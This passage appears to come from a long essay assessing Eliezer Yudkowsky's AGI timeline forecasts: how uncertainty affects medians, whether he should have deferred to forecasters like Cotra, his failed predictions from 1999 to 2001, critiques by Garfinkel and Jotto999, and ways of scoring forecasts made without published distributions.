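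The most spread-out distribution also depends on how the forecaster divides up time. Two forecasters can both say that they have favoured no possibility over another and still have different medians. The median is fifty years away for one who thinks every year of the next century is equally likely, but ten years away for one who thinks AGI is as likely to take between one and ten years as between ten and a hundred.

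Humbali has a slightly stronger case than Yudkowsky allows. A forecaster in 2021 who expected AGI around 2035 could spread probability over only fourteen years before that date, but over unlimited time after it. Suppose they think 2030, 2035 and 2040 are equally likely, then become less sure and change these to 2025, 2035 and 2075. The median is still 2035, but the average has moved from 2035 to 2045. Greater uncertainty often makes the average later, but it needn't change the median.

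Evidence that one's errors tend to go in one direction is a better reason to change a date. Yudkowsky had already moved his AGI dates slightly later for this reason, though he didn't say by how much, and he wasn't trying to arrive at 2050.

### Should he have given other forecasters some weight?

A weaker piece of advice is to give some weight to the views of other people who have thought carefully about the question. The answer about 50,000 years doesn't address this advice, which depends on what particular people believe and why, and doesn't assume that later dates are humbler. Suppose Yudkowsky gave AGI a 60% chance by 2040. Cotra's 2020 forecast gave transformative AI about a 25% chance by then. If he had given her forecast a fifth of the weight, his probability would have fallen to 53%. Moving his median past 2040 would have required giving it almost 30%.

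Yudkowsky answered this advice separately. He asked whose opinions he was supposed to adopt, and whether to include the average person on the street. He said he had noticed at sixteen that AGI would matter, long before most of the people now arguing with him, and that he didn't regard them as his equals in judgement. He would listen to their arguments, but their disagreement alone was "not an argument".

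The choice of forecasters matters. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, said in 2011 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, so giving weight to his view could well have made Yudkowsky's median earlier. Adding up forecasters' opinions can also count the same evidence twice. Karnofsky had said that Cotra's report was the largest influence on his timeline apart from other people's judgement, so his agreement with her added little evidence.

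But these are reasons to choose forecasters carefully. Yudkowsky gave Cotra's forecast no weight, which was consistent with choosing carefully if he was right that her method was worthless. His early interest in AGI only weakly supports going further and ignoring everyone else's judgement about dates, because noticing that a technology will matter is a different skill from predicting when it will arrive. He also believed dates were so hard to predict that even his own probabilities were only intuitions. The less reliable a person's intuition is, the more they can gain from averaging it with other people's, as long as those people aren't all making the same mistake.

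### Can someone act on a date without giving one?

Yudkowsky accepted that his plans revealed a probability distribution over when AGI would arrive, whether he stated it or not. He wrote that if they didn't, he must be acting incoherently. An invented example shows how a plan can reveal such a belief. A quick research project takes five years and has a 10% chance of solving alignment, while a slow one takes twenty years and has a 30% chance. Both are useless if AGI comes first. If there is a 90% chance that AGI is more than five years away, the quick project has a 9% chance of success overall. The slow project does at least as well only if there is at least a 30% chance that AGI is more than twenty years away. Someone who chooses the quick project is therefore acting as though there is at least a 70% chance of AGI within twenty years.

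They don't have to work this out to make the choice, so they can consistently act on a date while declining to state one. In the fire alarm essay, Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine how they would act if everyone agreed that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in some number of years. He thought many of them would find that they already knew enough to act.

A probability can be useful even when the timing is hard to predict. A commenter on the same essay gave the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The player always expects to need twenty more rolls, even just before the last one. Nobody knows which roll will end the game, but there is about a 50% chance it will end within fourteen. AGI is harder to forecast because nobody knows how many sides the die has, but a rough probability can still be better than none. Without one, outsiders have to guess at Yudkowsky's reasoning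 from his behaviour, and they can't tell later how wrong he was.

### Which MIRI decisions depended on dates?

In December 2020 MIRI decided to give up its main line of research, which Soares explained partly by "our sense of how far off AGI may be". But he didn't know whether the research had failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff kept trying to rescue the research.

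Another plan suggests that MIRI's leaders weren't confident that AGI was only two or three years away. MIRI said in the same update that it might leave the San Francisco Bay Area "for several years", partly because its researchers had worked well in quieter places during the pandemic. In 2021 it looked for a property of at least 20 acres, and ideally more than 50, where it could add buildings and buy more land nearby over the years. It wanted to start working there without first spending six months or more on construction. It later abandoned the move, mainly because it had become less sure of its strategy and didn't want to sacrifice a lot based on a guess about what MIRI would look like in two or five years. MIRI didn't mention when AGI might arrive in its published reasons. People who were nearly sure of AGI by 2024 would have had little use for land to build on gradually, though people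 with a median of 2035 could easily have wanted it.

MIRI also stopped running formal fundraisers after 2019. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said it had received major donations in 2020 and 2021 and had scaled back its alignment research while it reconsidered its strategy. An organisation without a plan it believes in needs less money however far away AGI is, so the lack of fundraisers is little evidence of when MIRI expected AGI.

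Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" post of April 2022 depended even less on a date. He thought humanity was so unlikely to survive AGI that people should stop expecting to save it and aim instead to improve the odds, however slightly. He proposed valuing every doubling of the odds equally, so going from one in a thousand to two in a thousand would be worth as much as going from one in a hundred to two in a hundred. This advice is the same whether AGI comes in 2027 or 2050, although more time would improve the odds.

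### What MIRI said later

By January 2024, MIRI had put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and doubted that alignment research would "have time to bear fruit" unless such an agreement provided more time. This strategy depends on time being short, but not on AGI arriving in a particular year. MIRI also has another reason not to name a year, since the date of AGI would depend partly on whether governments agreed to the halt.

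Yudkowsky and Soares took much the same position in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider it fairly easy to predict that someone will eventually build a technology the laws of physics allow, but much harder to predict when, and the claim in their title gives no date.

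## Do Yudkowsky's earlier failed forecasts count against the later ones?

Yudkowsky's earlier failed forecasts do count against his later ones to some extent. In his early twenties he was very confident that smarter-than-human AI would arrive by about 2020, and he was wrong. That is a good reason to distrust any date he bases on reasoning he keeps private, as he did in 2021. It is a much weaker reason to distrust his published arguments, and it doesn't show that his later dates were too early, because he has also underestimated AI progress. Events since 2021 have lent some support to his later view, but he said too little at the time to show how much credit he deserves.

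### The forecasts of 1999 to 2001

Yudkowsky's early forecasts were mostly about the Singularity, which he defined as the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence. He expected it to come from a "seed AI", a program that starts out less clever than people and repeatedly redesigns itself. He most feared nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, which he thought somebody would use to destroy the Earth.

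Most of the statements below come from Yudkowsky's writing at the time: the mailing-list messages *Major Technologies* (1999), *Re: Singularity?* (1999) and *Re: Posthuman Politics*, and a book-length plan, *The Plan to Singularity* (2000). He quoted the dates 2020 and 2015 himself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, quoted the "no later than 2010" guess and the institute's forecast in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022).

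| Date | Statement | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 1999 | Singularity or extinction by 2025, at the earliest 2005 and at the latest 2040 | Forecast with a range |
| 1999 | Seed AI takes off in 2020; a war fought with nanotechnology comes before 2015 | Best estimates |
| 1999 | Nanotechnology arrives no later than 2010 | Guess |
| September 1999 | Other researchers will need until about 2020; he would like to finish by 2005 | Forecast and wish |
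| January 2000 | Finish a seed AI by 2010, preferably by 2005 | Deadline |
| 2001 | The institute's AI passes human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Forecast about his own project |
| Probably October 2001 | 90% chance of the Singularity between 2005 and 2020 | Probability |

The dates 2005 and 2010 in the plan were targets. Yudkowsky wrote there that 2010 was "not the most likely date" but the probable deadline for beating more destructive technologies. When he announced the plan in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), he said that even meeting the target depended on starting soon. *The next 100 months* (1999) describes the Singularity Institute testing an AI in July 2007 on the whole planet's spare computing power, but he called this his "hoped-for timeline". Missing these targets doesn't make them failed forecasts, but he chose the 2010 deadline because he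 wrongly thought nanotechnology was close.

His dates also moved earlier as he became more involved. In January 1999 his central date was 2025. By 2001, when he was running his own project, it was 2008 or 2010. He explained in a note added to the plan that he now thought a private team might manage what he had first expected to require a whole industry. This looks like ordinary overconfidence about one's own project.

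The last message in the table is the most damaging, because it gives a probability. Yudkowsky allowed until 2025 for the Singularity if nobody organised an effort to bring it about. He called a Singularity as late as 2050 "absurd" and not worth planning for, barring a nuclear war or a violent revolt against technology. He thought people who planned for 2040 were afraid of public embarrassment. One miss at 90% confidence would be forgivable, but Yudkowsky had also assigned almost no probability to the decades after 2025.

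The message also weakens an excuse Yudkowsky made in the 2021 essay. Humbali, his invented critic, complains that Yudkowsky didn't put a probability distribution on his forecast as a teenager in 1999. Yudkowsky answers that almost nobody did so then. But he had given a minimum and a maximum in January 1999, and by 2001 he was stating a probability.

### AlphaGo and errors in the other direction

In 2016 Yudkowsky lost a large bet on AlphaGo because he had expected slower progress. GPT-2 and GPT-3 then did better than he expected, and in 2021 he guessed that gains from the GPT design would soon level off. So he hasn't always expected AI too early.

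Yudkowsky's errors seem to have come from two separate beliefs. He was too optimistic about how soon a few insights would produce an AI that could redesign itself, and he underestimated what simple methods could do with a lot of computing power. Correcting only the first error would move his forecasts later, while correcting only the second would move them earlier. Nobody can tell from the record alone which correction should be larger.

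### The case against trusting him

Garfinkel was writing mainly about Yudkowsky's estimates of extinction risk, not his AGI dates. He argued that Yudkowsky's record in forecasting technology was "at best fairly mixed" and that Yudkowsky tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence. He concluded that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a long time thinking about AI risk.

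He gave six examples but called only two fairly clear-cut, the forecasts about nanotechnology and about the institute's own AI. To support the second, he quoted the institute's claims for Flare, a programming language it was designing in 2001 and expected to solve problems that no other language realistically could. He also quoted a 2005 essay in which Yudkowsky still seemed to think that a very small, brilliant team could build AGI.

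Garfinkel's example from 2008 has more to do with timing than his other examples. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers making a breakthrough with "a brain in a box in a basement", and the AI then rewriting itself. If that were possible, AGI could have arrived in almost any year, whatever computers cost. Garfinkel thought the importance of computing power and data in later AI fitted Hanson's side better. He admitted that Hanson had praised Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky believes he came out of that debate better than Hanson did.

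Garfinkel said that he had cherry-picked these cases, and he gave himself about a 50% chance of later wanting to correct something. The cherry-picking matters because even a well-calibrated forecaster who makes thirty independent claims at 90% confidence has an 82% chance of getting at least two wrong, so a critic looking for two failures will usually find them. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either defended his conclusion about deference properly or dropped it.

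A pseudonymous forum user, Jotto999, objected to something else, which was that Yudkowsky implied he had a good forecasting record when he had none. Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022) compares him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession that nobody can date, then takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 set four conditions for a real record:

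- the forecaster publishes the forecasts in advance;
- they are clear enough for people to agree on whether the event happened;
- they include probabilities;
- there are enough of them to rule out luck or cherry-picking.

Yudkowsky had mocked forecasters on Metaculus for changing their AGI dates in "excruciatingly predictable directions", but hadn't entered a distribution of his own. Without one, even a claim about direction means little. One commenter noted that the Metaculus date for general AI was 2036 in July 2022, 2043 that September and later 2038. Anyone who had predicted only a five-year move in one direction, whichever they chose, would have been right at some point.

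Jotto999 praised Yudkowsky for betting with Caplan and Christiano, and thought he should practise on shorter questions as well. Doing well on three-year questions doesn't prove that someone can answer thirty-year ones, but people who do badly on short questions are unlikely to do better on long ones.

These conditions also limit how critics can use the old failures. Another commenter complained that Jotto999 wouldn't count Yudkowsky's vague successes but shared Garfinkel's list of vague failures. Jotto999 agreed that Garfinkel's list wasn't a proper record either, but thought it fair to point out bad guesses by someone who implied that he had made good ones. That is a reasonable answer to boasting, but it doesn't show how far to move Yudkowsky's median.

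*The AI Timelines Scam*, an essay Jessica Taylor published in 2019 after leaving MIRI, argued that people in the field gain money and attention by saying that AGI is near. This applies less to Yudkowsky than to a company selling AI. He published no date, MIRI stopped running formal fundraisers after 2019, and its biggest funder was the organisation whose staff had forecast 2050. Still, MIRI's work seems more urgent if AGI is close, and that could have influenced what its staff believed. Such an incentive is a reason to discount a date given without an explanation, but it can't show that a published argument is wrong.

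### How much should a young man's forecasts weigh?

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before Soares and later worked at Open Philanthropy, read a draft of the 2021 essay and thought it should acknowledge the 1999 forecast. Yudkowsky agreed this was fair but refused to draw a lesson from that forecast. He disliked people who get something wrong when they are young and then argue that nobody else could do better. He was explaining why he wouldn't use his own failure against Cotra, not defending his later dates.

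Elsewhere in the essay he gives a rule that does apply to them. He says a new argument should be judged on its merits, and that the failure of older, different arguments justifies some scepticism but not "invincible skepticism". But an old failure is still relevant if the new argument repeats the same mistake. He used this rule against people who had revived Moravec's method.

By that rule, the early failures count against only part of Yudkowsky's 2021 position. In 2001 he thought he already understood most of what a seed AI needed. In 2021 he expected AGI to take at least one more big insight, and he wouldn't name a year. His argument that growing knowledge reduces the resources needed to build AGI doesn't depend on his old designs. But he also told readers that 2050 was too late, based on a model he mostly kept private. His private judgement about what AGI required had failed before, so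 readers had good reason to be wary of it.

One of Garfinkel's critics compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad high-school essay. Garfinkel replied that very few people of that age decide that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then start an organisation and spend years trying to prevent it. The forecast also closely resembled what Yudkowsky later believed about AI. Garfinkel's argument is stronger, because Yudkowsky was 22 when he called 2050 absurd and in his mid-twenties when he still had hopes for a very small team.

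There is also evidence that he changed. He has disavowed his writing from before 2003, and he was sent a standard book on errors of judgement only in about 2002. In 2001 he put 90% of his probability on a fifteen-year span, whereas the planning horizon he gave in 2016 covered thirty-two years. Garfinkel said that, as far as he knew, Yudkowsky had never publicly taken his failed forecasts into account. That was a little unfair, since the 2021 essay quotes the 1999 forecast and describes its author as "plainly and simply wrong".

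Ngo objected to Garfinkel's conclusion more than to his examples. He called a mixed record "the price of entry" for anyone who makes big claims in a new field, and thought many people with cleaner records had simply claimed less. He agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but suggested correcting for that and still giving Yudkowsky's ideas a lot of weight, because he thought knowing which ideas to take seriously matters more than having exact probabilities.

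Another commenter replied that the probabilities can matter enormously to someone deciding what to fund. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction matters in only one world in 10,000, whereas a 50% chance only halves its value. Correcting AGI dates for overconfidence affects such decisions less. Suppose someone takes Yudkowsky to mean a 60% chance of AGI within fifteen years and cuts that to 30%. The chance that a fifteen-year research programme will finish in time rises from 40% to 70%, so the programme becomes less than twice as valuable.

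### Was he right about 2050?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky argued almost the reverse of Garfinkel's case. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky 2025), he accused Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism movement of having had "bad AI timelines". He believed they had reached these timelines by invalid reasoning, and that the timelines had controlled funding and crowded out saner views. In the comments he described his 2021 essay as clearly correct in retrospect.

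Cotra's later forecasts support Yudkowsky's view that her 2020 dates were too late. Her 2020 model gave transformative AI roughly a 5% chance of arriving by 2028 and 10% by 2031 or 2032. By 2025 she gave about 25% and 50% for those years, though for a weaker milestone.

Several commenters thought he was claiming too much. One, who knew Open Philanthropy's grants, believed that most of its AI safety money had gone to work aimed at timelines shorter than thirty years. Another pointed out that Cotra had expected training runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Her forecast was too late, but it was much closer than that of a group of superforecasters (people with unusually good records on short-term questions), who predicted in 2022 that the most expensive run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050.

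Earlier that year, people on the same forum had argued over whether "well before 2050" was a real prediction, and so whether Yudkowsky was entitled to mock someone who had published a probability distribution. It was a very loose prediction, but still a real one, since AGI first arriving in 2070 would count against it.

One commenter thought Yudkowsky was treating Cotra's median as if it were her whole forecast. A 52-year-old American woman in 1990 could expect to live until about 2020, but 5% of such women died by 2005. One of those early deaths would not make the life tables wrong. Similarly, AGI in 2033 would be early under Cotra's forecast, but she had allowed for it.

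Yudkowsky said in the December discussion that his answer to Cotra had amounted to "You don't know, I don't know". He had said her dates were too late only because people are entitled to ask a critic which way an estimate is wrong. If that was all he meant, he can claim credit for the direction but not for a date. A commenter replied that his bet with Caplan and his kindergarten tweet had implied that AI able to destroy humanity would arrive between 2028 and 2030. The commenter converted Cotra's median to about 2056 for the same event, and thought her forecast would look better than his if it happened after 2037. That year is a sensible dividing line if errors are judged in proportion to the wait. It is sixteen years after 2021, which is twice the wait of roughly eight years in Yudkowsky's implied forecast and a little under half the thirty-five years in Cotra's.

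### Scoring a forecast without a distribution

Yudkowsky's score depends on probabilities he didn't publish. Cotra gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036. The table compares her forecast with those of three hypothetical versions of Yudkowsky, each of whom could truthfully say that his median was well before 2050. It assumes that AGI and transformative AI are the same event, and gives each version's credit relative to Cotra's in bits, as in the Olympiad bet.

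| Invented Yudkowsky | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | Credit if it arrives by then | Credit if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median 2030 | 75% | +2.3 bits | −1.8 bits |
| Median 2040, widely spread | 35% | +1.2 bits | −0.4 bits |
| Median 2040, narrowly spread | 12% | −0.3 bits | About 0 |

If AGI arrives in 2033, Yudkowsky could deserve either five times as much weight as Cotra or slightly less than she does. Bensinger's report of a median before 2038 favours the higher figure, but that was a colleague's impression from about a year after the essay. In the 2025 dispute, a friend of Cotra's made a similar estimate, guessing that she would have given 10% to AGI arriving between 2025 and 2036 and that people with short timelines might have given 40%, which would earn them two bits. The friend also noted that some of those people had expected AGI already and should lose credit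 for that.

The 2001 forecast is easier to score because it came with a probability. Yudkowsky gave at most a 10% chance that the Singularity would not arrive between 2005 and 2020, so a rival who had given it a 30% chance of arriving in that period would have outscored him by at least 2.8 bits. He later outscored Christiano by one bit on the Olympiad. Subtracting one score from the other would be a mistake because each compares him with a different person, on a different question and at a different age.

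Two results would be weak evidence about his reliability in any case. Suppose he is equally likely to be a forecaster whose 90% claims come true 90% of the time or one whose 90% claims come true only 70% of the time. A single failure raises the chance that he is the overconfident one from 50% to 75%, and he would then need five successes in a row to bring it below 50%. AGI will arrive only once, so even if it arrived exactly when he forecast, that would add just one success.
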